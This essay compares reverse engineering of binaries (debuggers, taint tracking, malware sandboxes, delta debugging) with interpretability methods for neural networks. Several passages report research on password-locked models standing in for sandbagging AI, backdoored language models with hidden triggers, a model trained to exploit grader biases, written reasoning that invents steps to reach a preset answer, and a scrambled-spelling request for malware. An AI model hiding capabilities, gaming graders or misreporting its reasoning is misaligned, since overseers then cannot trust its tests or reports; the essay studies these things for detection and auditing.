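# Dynamic analysis, fuzzing and symbolic execution compared with activation-based interpretability of neural networks

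## What running a program or a model shows that reading it does not

Reverse engineering means finding out how a finished thing works without its plans. In software, that thing is usually a binary, the file of machine instructions that a compiler produces from source code. Compiling removes the programmer's comments and, in most commercial programs, the names, so a quantity called "price" becomes a numbered position in memory. Malware analysts start from this file, as do people looking for security flaws in products whose source code is private. Mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine-learning research, takes the same approach to trained neural networks, which have no source code. In both fields, an analyst can read the object or run it and observe what happens.

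### Reading and running a binary

Static analysis is the study of a program without running it. A disassembler turns the program's bytes into assembly language, the written form of machine instructions, and a decompiler produces an approximation of the source code. Dynamic analysis means running the program and observing what happens. A debugger can pause it at a chosen instruction (a breakpoint) and show the contents of memory, and monitoring tools log its requests to the operating system.

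*Reverse Engineering* (Bletsch, 2024), a set of lecture slides from Duke University, gives an example in which running a program shows what it needs with very little effort. The program prints that the user is not authorised and stops. A log of its system calls shows a failed attempt to open a file named ".hidden_authorization_file". Creating a file with that name makes the program work, so there is no need to read its instructions. If the program had also checked the file's contents, the log would not have shown what to put there, because it records only what goes in and out. Seeing the computation in between requires a disassembler or a debugger.

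A much smaller program will serve as a running example. It reads one number x, stored in 32 bits, so x can take any of 4,294,967,296 values. It computes 3x + 7. If the result is 1,000,000,000, it takes a hidden branch and does something different; otherwise it prints "OK". Arithmetic in 32 bits wraps around like a car's odometer, but because 3 is odd, no two values of x give the same result, so only x = 333,333,331 opens the branch.

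Suppose a program multiplies its input x by one number, adds another, then compares the result with a third and jumps. An analyst reading the disassembly can use school algebra to find the x that satisfies the comparison. An analyst who only runs the program might try 5, 12 and a million and get "OK" each time. For a similar check against one fixed 32-bit value, *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) puts the chance of a hit at 1 in 2^32 per random input. At a million tries a second, an analyst could still test every 32-bit value in about 72 minutes. If x had 64 bits, the same search would take more than half a million years, but the algebra would take no longer.

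The general form of this contrast comes from Ernst's *Static and dynamic analysis*. Static analysis considers all the behaviours a program might show. It is typically sound, meaning that its conclusions hold for every input, but less precise as a result. For a function that returns an absolute value, a cautious analysis might report only that the result is never negative, or merely that it is a number. Dynamic analysis is exact about the runs it covers, and sometimes quickly answers questions that static analysis cannot. For example, even exponential-time static algorithms can fail to determine whether two pointers refer to the same place in memory, but a running program can check this in a single machine cycle. The answer is guaranteed only for that run. A thousand "OK"s show only that those thousand inputs gave "OK", and Ernst warns that it can be hard to tell a property of the program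 from a property of the chosen inputs.

Ernst also thinks people exaggerate the difference between static and dynamic analysis. Some static tools consider only executions that run each loop at most once. Both methods generalise from a subset of executions, but they choose the subset differently.

### Reading and running a trained network

A neural network is a long calculation whose fixed form is called its architecture. The input, such as a picture or a piece of text, is converted to a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies its list by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function and passes the result to the next layer. Training sets the weights by starting from random values and repeatedly adjusting all of them so that the outputs fit the examples better. A large language model has billions of weights. The intermediate numbers computed for a particular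 input are called its activations.

Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal note of June 2022, lined the two subjects up as follows.

| Reverse engineering of programs | Mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|
| Program binary | Network parameters (the weights) |
| Processor, virtual machine or interpreter | Network architecture |
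| Program state, memory | Activations in each layer |
| Variable, memory location | Neuron, or a direction in the activations that stands for a feature |

A neuron here is one position in a layer's list of numbers, and a feature is a meaningful property of the input, such as the presence of a car in a picture. Static analysis of a network means studying its weights, and dynamic analysis means feeding it inputs. In dynamic analysis, an analyst may look only at the outputs, which is behavioural testing, or record the activations, or change them during the calculation to see the effect. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reserves the word "mechanistic" for work that manipulates the internals to establish causes.

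Olah points out that the number of possible inputs to a network grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model works in), there are about 10^470 prompts of a hundred tokens, so no one will understand the network by tabulating its outputs. Programs also have too many possible inputs to tabulate, but programmers can understand them because code is what Olah calls a "non-exponential description" of what the program does. The line "3x + 7 = 1,000,000,000" covers four billion cases without listing any. Olah argues that weights are also a finite description, if people can somehow understand them.

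Atkinson's *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (2024) states that a network's weights and architecture fully specify what it does on every possible input. This is true, but until recently nobody could learn much about a network's behaviour by reading its weights alone. In 2026 Takehi and colleagues at MIT had a language model read the weights. According to *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), which summarises their study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received the raw weights of four small game-playing networks as text and correctly named the game each one played, with no tools and no list of candidates.

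Follow-up studies were less encouraging. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, reproduced the result in 12 out of 12 attempts, but found that most of the information sits in the input layer, where a simple heatmap shows a person much the same thing. On three games they invented, Astra recovered where objects stood on the board but mostly missed how the game worked. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters. Opus did local arithmetic well. It worked out that one network had stopped after roughly three training steps, and that the outputs of another fell into two groups, which were vehicles and animals. When Ahmed renumbered the outputs, Opus still found the groups but named their members by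 the standard numbering, so that automobile and truck became deer and horse. All nine pairs it interpreted were wrong. These are mostly single runs on small networks, and size seems to matter a good deal. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a finding by Liu and Yang that Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably and did worse at 3,457.

The closest thing to a hidden branch in these experiments is a small language model poisoned to misbehave when a trigger appears. Goworek and colleagues had Astra read such models' weights as plain text, without running any code. It identified a model poisoned during training in 10 of 10 runs, and one poisoned by extra training afterwards in 7 of 10. It never found the trigger or described the malicious behaviour, both of which a reader of the little program gets from a few lines of assembly. Reading weights this way provides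 neither a guarantee for all inputs nor exactness about any one of them, the two benefits Ernst distinguishes. In one of the MIT experiments, as Ahmed reports it, Astra could not tell from the weights which of two language models was sycophantic (prone to telling users what they want to hear). It could tell once it was allowed to inspect their attention patterns, which show what earlier text a model draws on at each step and exist only when the model runs on an input.

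### How reverse engineers divide their time

Reading works much better on binaries than on neural network weights, but software analysts still read only selected parts of a binary, according to Itay Yona, an expert in software and hardware reverse engineering. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda published his notes of a call with Yona as *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*. Binaries run to hundreds of megabytes, and Yona considers translating a whole one a massive waste of time. Analysts mainly run the program on many inputs to get a feel for it from outside. They then guess what might be going on inside, look for inputs on which rival guesses would disagree, and read only the parts needed to decide between them. Beginners get lost tracking every value, while experts skim for telling details. For example, a block full of floating-point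 multiplication that is reached from image-handling code is very likely decompressing a picture. The aim is rarely to recover the full source code, contrary to what Nanda had assumed.

In *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*, Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2020) observed 16 reverse engineers, each with at least three years' experience. Each engineer reconstructed a recent job, usually with a shared screen, while an interviewer asked about every decision. The work fell into three phases. In the overview, 15 of the 16 listed the text strings in the binary and its calls to system libraries, and seven also ran the program to see how it behaved. They then scanned the promising parts for familiar constants, strings and patterns of control flow. They switched from mainly reading the code to mainly running it only in the last phase, focused experimentation, when 13 executed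 the code under chosen conditions to test a hypothesis and 12 used a debugger. They then returned to scanning with what they had learned and repeated the cycle.

The sixteen mostly read first, whereas Yona runs the program first. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because their early reading was skimming to find something worth testing. Even in the last phase, nobody read more than about 50 lines closely. Those who read line by line had few lines to read or a program that was inconvenient to run. One was studying the software of a cheap camera and did not want to spend time on an emulator.

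Reading the code settled some questions that running it could not. One engineer wanted to know whether a function could return without writing to a certain variable, which would let an attacker read leftover memory. Two of the function's four paths wrote to the variable, and the other two returned −1, after which the program exits. The flaw therefore could not occur on any input. Votipka and colleagues caution that their counts may omit methods that participants use but did not mention, and that a study of this kind cannot show which process works best.

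### A model with a password

A password-locked model is the neural counterpart of the program with the hidden branch. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) describes making such models by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further. The training data pair ordinary prompts with answers from a much weaker model, and prompts that have a password before and after them with answers from a capable model. The resulting model answers well when the password is present and imitates the weak model when it is not. In one case, a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model learned to write code as badly as a one-billion-parameter Pythia model when the password was absent.

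Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and that the capability is hidden from anyone who does not know such a prompt. Poor test answers therefore do not show that a model lacks an ability, just as repeated "OK" outputs do not show that a program has no other branch. Blind guessing is less likely to succeed with a model, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token passwords.

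These models are useful because their makers know the right answer. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, use them as stand-ins for models that sandbag, or hide their abilities on a test. They required each locked model to score at least ten percentage points higher on some task with the password than without it, and the password could not hint at the solution. They also caution that a locked model's hidden abilities may be easier to bring out than those of a model that underperforms for its own reasons.

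### Where the likeness gives out

The locked model and the little program look much alike from outside, but the program contains a comparison and a jump, and on any run the jump either happens or it doesn't. One of the sixteen engineers said of reading a trace, "You could say this was hit or this wasn't hit." A typical network performs the same multiplications and additions for every prompt, with or without the password, and only the values differ. Some units do act as switches (a common kind outputs zero whenever its sum is negative), but a large network has an enormous number of them, and the lock may be spread across many. An analyst therefore has no single place to check whether the hidden branch ran.

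A program also has an author, and Yona advises getting into that person's mindset and asking how they would reasonably have done the job. *Reading Made-Up Minds*, a personal essay, points out that a binary is as much a mass of numbers as a set of weights is, but we know that compiled code had a source. Goworek and colleagues come close to testing whether this history matters. Astra can write the weights of a small network directly from a design. Its network for the game Breakout used only 815 of 20,486 available weights, whereas a network that learned the game by trial and error uses nearly all its weights, most of them tiny. Two language models, given the weights and the game's rules and source code but unable to run the network, translated it back into Python. Both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tried. When told nothing about the game, the same models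 still produced programs that matched the network's outputs on every board. But people train networks largely for tasks that nobody knows how to write down. On one such task, recognising handwritten digits, a network written by Astra was about 50% accurate, against 97% for a trained one.

Activations are in one respect easier to work with than a program's memory. Some malware checks for a debugger and changes its behaviour, but anyone who has a network's weights can record every activation exactly without disturbing the calculation. It is harder to tell what the activations represent. Most bytes in a program hold one thing each, partly because processors work in bytes, so memory divides fairly naturally into variables. Olah thinks a similar effect sometimes lines features up with single neurons, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and he considers splitting activations into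 separately understandable pieces arguably the central task of the field. Yona called this the big difference from his own work, where input formats are standard and well known. Probes, which are small classifiers that read one chosen property from the activations, partly solve this problem.

A network is also differentiable almost everywhere, so calculus gives, for every weight, the direction in which a small change would improve a given output. Training depends on these gradients, and an analyst can use them too. The little program has no gradient to follow, because 333,333,330, which is one away from the answer, produces the same "OK" as 12. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned their locked models on good answers without using the password. For tasks with long answers, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, although multiple-choice questions took a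 few hundred. A software analyst can also change a binary's behavior by forcing a jump, but has to find the jump first.

People who build automated reverse-engineering tools raise a further objection, which affects how much of Yona's advice carries over to neural networks. Experts can skim a program because software developed over decades does the tedious part. Before anyone looks at a large binary, packages such as IDA, Ghidra and Binary Ninja may spend hours mapping which code can lead where and how data moves, and producing something close to C for a human to read. The observational study supports this. The engineers who began with strings and library calls listed them in a disassembler, which links each entry to the code that uses it, and nine of the sixteen worked with a decompiler. Tools for networks are younger and do less. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026)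 describes TransformerLens, a software library that Nanda first developed, as a response to standard machine-learning software being designed for training models rather than taking trained ones apart. For now, an interpretability researcher who skips most of a network, as an expert skips most of a program, has much less help in deciding what is safe to skip.

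## Recording what happens in a run

Recording a run is often the fastest way to find the few parts of a program worth reading. In *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yona gives the example of an analyst who wants to know how Photoshop checks serial numbers. A wrong number makes a dialog box pop up, and a Windows program can open such a box by calling the system function MessageBoxA. The analyst loads Photoshop into a debugger, sets a breakpoint on every call that opens a pop-up, and types in a wrong number. One breakpoint stops the program just before the box appears, which narrows the search from hundreds of megabytes to a single place.

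The code that opens the box is probably not the code that rejected the number, so the analyst next looks at the call stack. When one function calls another, the program uses a region of memory called the stack to save the address where it should resume afterwards. If function A called function B, and B called MessageBoxA, the addresses for returning to B and to A are both on the stack when the program stops. The debugger lists them, and the analyst reads the code around those addresses, looking for a comparison followed by a jump. The list includes only unfinished calls, and the analyst has to infer from it where the check happened. If A called a function C to check the number, got back "invalid" and then called B, C is no longer listed, and the analyst has to notice the call to C while reading A.

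A search can also start from the file. Bletsch works through a 2015 NSA challenge in which a program decrypts only the messages addressed to its owner. Searching the disassembly for the error message leads to an instruction that compares a value with the hexadecimal number 4756, which looks like the ownership check. To test this guess, Bletsch runs the program, stops it at that instruction and forces the next jump to go the other way.

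### System calls and sandboxes

A program can do arithmetic on its own, but it needs the operating system to open a file or send data over a network. Each request is a system call, and a logging tool records its name, arguments and result. Most entries are uninformative. In Bletsch's log of the program that needed an authorisation file, the first 32 of the 37 calls only load libraries and set up memory.

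Malware analysts run unknown programs in a sandbox, an isolated machine that keeps such a log automatically. In *Exploring Multiple Execution Paths for Malware Analysis*, Moser, Kruegel and Kirda describe a sandbox built on an emulator, a program that imitates a whole computer. The sandbox starts the sample inside an emulated Windows 2000 machine and records its system calls. It then reports which files and settings the sample created or changed, and the sample's basic network activity. A person or another program has to judge whether those actions are malicious.

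How much monitoring code can record depends on where it runs. *An Analysis of Human-in-the-loop Approaches for Binary Analysis Automation* (Mantovani, 2022) compares the options. Code inserted into the malware's own process can record single instructions, but malware can easily detect it. A monitor in the operating system's kernel is faster and covers every process, but cannot follow individual instructions. An emulator can record individual instructions without modifying the malware's memory, but it is much slower. Academic sandboxes often use emulators anyway, while companies that process thousands of files a day mostly want a method with less overhead.

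Malware analysts often begin with a run, whereas the reverse engineers whom Votipka and colleagues observed mostly began by reading code. Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues (2021, *An Inside Look into the Practice of Malware Analysis*) interviewed 21 malware analysts at 18 companies. Most started either with dynamic analysis or with limited static analysis, such as extracting text strings. Their goals help explain the difference. One analyst needed only file fingerprints, internet addresses and domain names for a blocklist, and a sandbox report supplies the addresses and domain names without anyone reading code. Analysts were more likely to combine static and dynamic analysis when samples were more complex.

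### Following input through memory

A system-call log can show that a program read a file, but not where the contents went. Dynamic taint tracking shows where data goes by attaching a label to every byte that arrives from a chosen source, such as the network, and updating the labels as the program executes each instruction. Under the usual rule, a result gets a label if any of its inputs had one.

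Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley, in *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis*, illustrate the rule with three lines of code. The first line reads the input 20, doubles it and stores 40 in x. The second adds 5 and stores 45 in y. The third jumps to the instruction at address y. The input has a label, so x and y get one too, and the tool stops the program at the third line because whoever supplies the input could choose where the program goes next. In the small program with the hidden branch, the same rule labels x, then 3x + 7, then the comparison with 1,000,000,000. A single run with x = 5 therefore shows that the branch depends on the input, but not which input would make the program take it.

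Labels can miss a dependence between two values. Suppose a program sets y to 1 only if x equals 1. Anyone who sees y learns something about x, but y gets no label because no data moved from x to y. Schwartz and colleagues point out that no single run can reveal this dependence, because finding it requires comparing two paths and a run follows only one.

Labels can also spread too far. The network tool tcpdump uses the first byte of a packet to look up which printing function to call. If the tracker labels everything fetched from an input-dependent address, it raises an alarm on every non-trivial run of tcpdump. If it doesn't, it misses attacks that redirect a program through such a table. The right rule depends on whether missed attacks or false alarms are worse. *Panorama*, by Yin, Song and colleagues, extended tracking to the whole system to catch programs that spy on their users, such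 as keyloggers and password thieves.

### What reading the file misses

Mantovani counts a program as packed if its file stores the original instructions only in a form the processor cannot execute, such as encrypted or compressed, and the program recovers and executes them at run time. A disassembler applied to the file shows the unpacking routine and a block of meaningless data. The original instructions must appear in memory before the processor can execute them, so the analyst runs the program, watches for it to execute memory it has written, saves that memory, and reads it with ordinary static tools.

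It can be hard to tell from the file alone whether a program is packed. The traditional sign is high entropy, which means that the file uses the 256 possible byte values almost equally often, as encrypted and compressed data tend to. But a packer can scramble code without raising its entropy. The simplest XOR encryption replaces each byte value with another fixed value. This only changes which values are common, and shuffling the bytes doesn't change the counts. Mantovani and colleagues ran 50,000 Windows malware samples through a dynamic analysis that monitored memory accesses, and found that 31.5% of the packed samples used low-entropy schemes.

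A jump whose destination the program computes during the run causes a smaller problem. In tcpdump, the jump instruction alone does not show which printing function comes next. A run on an IPv4 packet shows it, but only for that packet. If the table of functions has a fixed size and known contents, static analysis can list every possible destination.

Programs also act on data that arrives from outside, such as the commands an attacker sends to a bot (a program that puts the infected computer under remote control). The file may contain the code for handling commands but not the commands themselves. A recording captures them if the attacker's server answers during the run. Moser and colleagues note that otherwise the bot will probably do nothing and the report will list no malicious actions.

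### Saving activations and reading them as words

An analyst can record everything a neural network computes during a run. A language model represents each token of its input as a long list of numbers, and each layer adds its results to the numbers in that list. Researchers save the lists with a hook, a small function that copies them as the model computes them. Malware analysts use the same word for code that intercepts a program's calls to system functions. A model with 40 layers and 4,000 numbers per token at each layer produces 16 million numbers for a prompt of 100 tokens. Unlike system functions, which have descriptive names such as MessageBoxA, these numbers have no labels to show the analyst where to look.

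The logit lens takes the least computation of the ways to make a layer's list of activations readable. A language model multiplies the last layer's list by a large table of weights to get one score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest score is the model's top prediction for what comes next. The logit lens applies this final step to the list from an earlier layer. Doing this at every layer gives a ranking of tokens for each layer, and the token the model finally predicts often ranks higher in later layers.

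Only the list of numbers is a recording. The claim that the model was "thinking of" a word at layer 20 is an inference that assumes layer 20 stores information in the format the final step reads. If it uses another format, the lens prints nonsense even though the information is there. Later layers can also reverse an earlier layer's apparent prediction. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) often found late-layer components in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that become active just before a likely word and lower its score. They suspect that these components regulate the model's confidence, but are unsure.

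### Probes

To build a probe, the analyst first chooses a question, such as whether a statement is true. The analyst then collects a few hundred true and false statements, runs the model on each, and saves the activations at one layer. Training finds a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum is high for true statements and low for false ones. Finally, the analyst measures how often the probe is right on statements it has not seen. This step is essential because a probe with 4,000 adjustable weights and 500 training examples can almost always fit any labelling, even a random one.

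High accuracy on new statements shows that a weighted sum of the activations can recover the labels, but not that the model uses that information. If the program with the hidden branch also stored its start time and never used it, a probe trained on the program's memory would read the time perfectly, but the time would have no effect on what the program prints. Similarly, a network's activations contain a lot of information about the input, and later layers may not use much of it.

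The probe may also have learned a different property that correlates with the label. If the false statements in the training set tend to be longer, a probe that detects length will score well, including on test statements collected in the same way. Testing on statements from a different source exposes some of these cases. To find out whether the model uses the labelled property, the analyst has to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

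### Inputs that most excite a unit

An analyst without a specific question can start from a single unit and look for what it responds to. The unit may be a neuron or a feature, which here means a pattern of activation that a separately trained network has learned to detect. The analyst runs the model on a large collection of text, records the unit's activation at every token, and reads the few dozen passages with the highest activations. If they are all about Texas, the analyst labels the unit "Texas".

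An analyst records a unit's activations but guesses its label from a tiny, unusual sample. If the unit is active on a million tokens and the analyst reads the top 20, the label is based on the 0.002% of cases with the strongest activations. Another collection of text could have different top passages. Lindsey and colleagues give an example of a label that is too broad. One of the features they grouped under "Texas" responds to text about law and government in Texas, which hardly matters when the prompt asks for a state capital but may matter a great deal in another prompt.

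In *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on methods, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tested a label. They had found many features that seemed to make Haiku produce a particular word. They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all twelve, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be. They found none, and each feature was active on only some of the prompts. They conclude more generally that labels are typically "much too coarse" to account for when features are active. Anyone who relies on a label should therefore write new inputs, decide which ought to activate the unit and which ought not to, and then run the model on them.

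### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how features combined to produce one output on one prompt. To build one, Ameisen and colleagues first train a replacement for part of the model. The original's neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The replacement has many more features than the original has neurons, and only a hundred or so are active at each token. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features. In a smaller 18-layer model, the replacement's top next word matched the original's on about half of a set of test prompts that left out the easiest words.

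For one prompt, they then add correction terms so that the replacement gives exactly the original's output. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine what earlier text each position draws on, and hold them fixed. This leaves only addition between features. If a feature has activation 2 and a connection of strength 0.5 to a later feature, it contributes 1.0. If another contributes −0.6, the later feature receives 0.4 in total and becomes active if that exceeds its threshold. These contributions are the arrows of the graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of them, so a program removes the least influential parts. This typically cuts the number of features and other points tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. A person then labels the remaining features and groups similar ones.

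Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". The graph has a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas and from there, together with features for "capital", to Austin. A direct path from Dallas to Austin operates alongside it. Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues treat such paths as hypotheses and test them by altering the same features in the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed both models in the same way, the effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew over the following layers.

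Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples come from the successes. Some failures occur because the method holds attention patterns fixed. When Haiku answered "(B) 1945" to a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to a feature active on text following "(b)". It didn't show how the model had picked out that option, because that depended on the attention patterns. Taint tracking has much the same weakness, since it also follows data from place to place and can miss the decision about which data to move.

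In another case, someone disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling. Haiku refused, but the graph for the scrambled words consisted almost entirely of correction terms, which nobody can interpret. Graphs also leave out inactive features. The model may answer wrongly because something suppressed a feature that normally leads it to say it cannot answer, and the graph would not show that feature.

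Even a graph that works can misrepresent how much a path matters. Lindsey and colleagues studied a version of Haiku trained to favour things that automated graders were said to like, including chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best soup ingredient, it answered "Chocolate". Features for the graders' biases were active, as in every conversation, but the graph showed them having only a weak influence and traced most of the answer to general cooking features. Suppressing the bias features nevertheless changed the answer to "vegetables".

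When the method works, a trained reader can often spot the key mechanism in under ten minutes and see the overall picture in one or two hours, although checking it takes longer. *Circuit Tracing* estimates the resources needed to apply the method to models whose weights are public, and Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for making graphs on such models. The method takes upfront work, but unlike a probe, a graph can suggest a mechanism that nobody had thought to look for. Lindsey and colleagues caution, however, that failing to find a problem this way would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

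### One run, one path

All these recordings describe a single run, or a set of runs that the analyst chose. Moser and colleagues measured how much such recordings can miss. They ran 308 malware samples, received in July 2006, in a sandbox extended to put taint labels on input such as the current time, the existence of a file, or data from the network. Whenever a labelled value decided a branch, the sandbox saved the program's state. Later it returned to that state, changed the input so that the program would take the other branch, and let it continue.

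Of the 308 samples, 172 used such input to choose a branch. In 151 of those, exploring the other branches increased the amount of code executed by more than 10%, and in 43 the amount more than tripled. The largest increase, about 3,400%, came from a worm that runs its harmful code only if its file name contains "upu.exe". The uploaded copy's name did not contain that string. The Blaster worm attacks only after the 15th of the month, from August onwards, so a run on 1 January would not show the attack.

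The additional code is not always malicious. Many samples check whether another copy is already running, and the extra path may only show that the program exits. But the increases would probably have been larger with more time, because the sandbox stopped after 100 seconds per sample and 42% of the samples still had unexplored paths.

An analyst of a neural network has no untaken branches to return to, and saved activations don't show which prompts the analyst did not try. Lindsey and colleagues found signs of planning in only about half of the Haiku rhyming poems they examined. In those poems, features for a possible rhyme word were active before the line began. For the rest, they could not tell whether the model had not planned or their features had missed the planned words.

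Comparing two prompts partly makes up for this. To find what keeps Haiku from admitting ignorance, the researchers used pairs of prompts about a famous person, Michael Jordan, and an invented one, Michael Batkin. They focused on features active on at least one prompt of each pair, so a feature inactive on one could still be found through the other. This works because they knew which difference to look for. Running a password-locked model without its password doesn't reveal which difference to look for.

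### Written reasoning as a log

The reasoning that many language models write out before they answer is more like a program's own log file than a log of its system calls. The operating system records system calls whatever the program's author intended, but the program's own log contains only what the author had it print. A check that prints nothing does not appear in that log, and the written reasoning may likewise omit parts of the model's computation.

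The written reasoning is also part of the computation, because the model computes each new word from the words before it. An analyst can therefore learn from the reasoning, but much of the computation doesn't appear in the text. For example, Haiku's answer about Dallas doesn't mention Texas, although features for Texas were active inside the model.

The text can also be wrong about how the model got its answer. In one case that Lindsey and colleagues traced, Haiku already had a target answer to a calculation. Its written steps looked like an ordinary derivation of that answer, but the graph showed that the model had worked backwards, making up an intermediate value so that the steps would lead to the target.

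Written reasoning is more informative for some models than for others. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become less monitorable, meaning that it was harder to tell from the text what the model was doing. For a model that uses tools, a record of the files it opened and the commands it ran is a useful check, provided that the surrounding software keeps the record and the model cannot edit it. The record covers only actions, so an analyst who wants to know how the model chose them still has to look at its activations.

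## Replacing part of the state during a run

A recording shows which values a program or network computed, but not which of them the output depended on. To find that out, an analyst can change a value in the middle of a run and let the run continue. For example, an analyst can start the small program with the hidden branch at x = 5 and stop it just before the comparison, when 3x + 7 is 22. If the analyst overwrites the 22 with 1,000,000,000 and resumes the run, the program takes the hidden branch, so the branch taken depends on this value.

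This is harder in larger programs, which hold thousands of values in memory at once. For most of them, a made-up replacement would break the program. Taking the replacements from a second run that behaved differently reduces both problems, because the analyst has to test only the values that differ between the two runs, and every replacement is a value the program computed.

### Finding the cause of a crash

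*Isolating Cause-Effect Chains from Computer Programs* (Zeller, 2002) automated this search with an algorithm called delta debugging. The algorithm needs a failing run, a passing run, and an automatic test that tells the two outcomes apart. The paper's main example is a crash in the C compiler GCC. Version 2.95.2 crashed on a ten-line function when its optimiser was on, but handled an empty file without crashing.

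Delta debugging narrows the difference between these two inputs by testing inputs in between. GCC compiled the function's header alone, and also the header with the lines that set up the variables. Adding the loop made it crash, so the loop contained a cause. After 21 tests, which took about two seconds, the passing and failing files differed only in the characters "+1.0".

The last two of those tests tried to split "+1.0" further. Removing only the "+" or only the "1.0" leaves a file that is not valid C, so GCC reports a syntax error. Zeller counts this outcome as unresolved because it is neither a success nor the crash under study. A test counts as a failure only if GCC crashes at the same instruction with the same unfinished function calls.

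Deleting "+1.0" avoids the crash but does not repair GCC, so Zeller applied the same search to GCC's memory. His tool starts GCC on two files that differ only in "+1.0" and uses a debugger to stop both runs at the same function. It lists the values that differ, copies some of them from the failing run into the passing one, and lets the passing run continue. If GCC then crashes in the original way, the copied values contain a cause. If GCC finishes normally, the copied values are not enough to cause the crash, and the tool searches the remaining differences.

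Pointers, which are variables that hold the memory address of other data, complicate the copying. In one of Zeller's examples, the same pointer held the address 0x81fc4e4 in the failing run and 0x81fc4a0 in the passing run. Copying the failing run's address into the passing run made GCC crash at once, because that address was not valid there. This outcome is also unresolved, since any program would crash if given a bad address. Zeller's solution was to treat memory as a graph in which a pointer is a link from one item to another. The tool compares the two graphs, and where an item exists only in the failing run, it creates that item in the passing run and links it at the right place.

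Zeller compared the two runs at three moments:

| Where both runs stop | Differing items | Tests | What the search isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the program | 1 | 0 | The name of the input file |
| Middle, as GCC optimises the code | 871 | 44 | An extra "plus" node in GCC's internal version of the code |
| Shortly before the crash | 1,224 | 15 | One pointer that links a node back to itself |

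Together these explain the crash. GCC stores the code it is compiling as a tree, and "+1.0" adds a "plus" node to it. A later step rearranges the tree and accidentally makes a node its own descendant. A function that walks down the tree then never reaches the bottom, and GCC crashes.

The number of tests depends on how many outcomes are unresolved. If every test clearly passes or fails, each one halves the remaining candidates, and n differences need at most log₂ n tests, which is about 10 for 871 differences. If nearly all are unresolved, the number can reach n² + 3n, or 761,254. The actual search took 44 tests because early ones were unresolved. Copying 436 values at once made GCC stop with an error about its inconsistent state, and so did copying the other half. The algorithm then tried smaller groups, which disturb the program less, until GCC ran normally again. Zeller says that this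 is why the worst case never occurs in practice.

A cause that the search isolates need not be the mistake in the program. Cleve and Zeller (2005) show this in *Locating Causes of Program Failures* with a small sorting program. Given 9, 8 and 7, it correctly prints 7, 8 and 9, but given 11 and 14, it prints 0 and 11. At the start of the sorting function, the two runs differ in 12 values, and delta debugging isolates the third element of the list, which is 0 in the failing run. Setting this element to 0 in the passing run produces the output 0, 8, 9, so the element's value is a cause of the failure. But the mistake is in the line that calls the sorting function, which gives it a length that is one too large, so the failing run sorts three elements when it should sort only two.

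Cleve and Zeller therefore also search for the moment when the cause moves from one variable to another. In this program, it moves from the number of arguments to the third element at the faulty line. They tested the method on 129 faulty versions of seven small C programs. It pinpointed the defect in under 5% of cases. In 26% it let a programmer skip at least 90% of the code, compared with 17% for the best earlier method, but in most cases the programmer still had a lot of code to read.

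### The same operation on a network

Activation patching replaces some of a network's activations in one run with activations saved from another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes it in six steps, using the example of finding which parts of a language model make it complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
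2. Choose which activations to replace, such as the output of one MLP layer (a block of neurons that processes each token separately).
3. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save those activations.
4. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite the chosen activations with the saved ones and let the later layers continue from there.
5. See how the scores for "Rome" and "Paris" have changed.
6. Repeat for every other layer or component of interest.

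If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the replaced layer carried information about the landmark. Heimersheim and Nanda contrast this with ablation, which sets activations to zero. Ablating a layer may harm the answer because the layer encoded that the prompt is in English or about a location. The Louvre prompt shares both properties, so using its activations preserves them. Using activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead show where the model stores the language.

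Steps 3 to 5 are what Zeller's tool does to GCC. It saves values from one run, inserts them into another at the same point, resumes that run and checks the outcome. Heimersheim and Nanda do not cite Zeller, so this match is an inference from the descriptions of the two methods.

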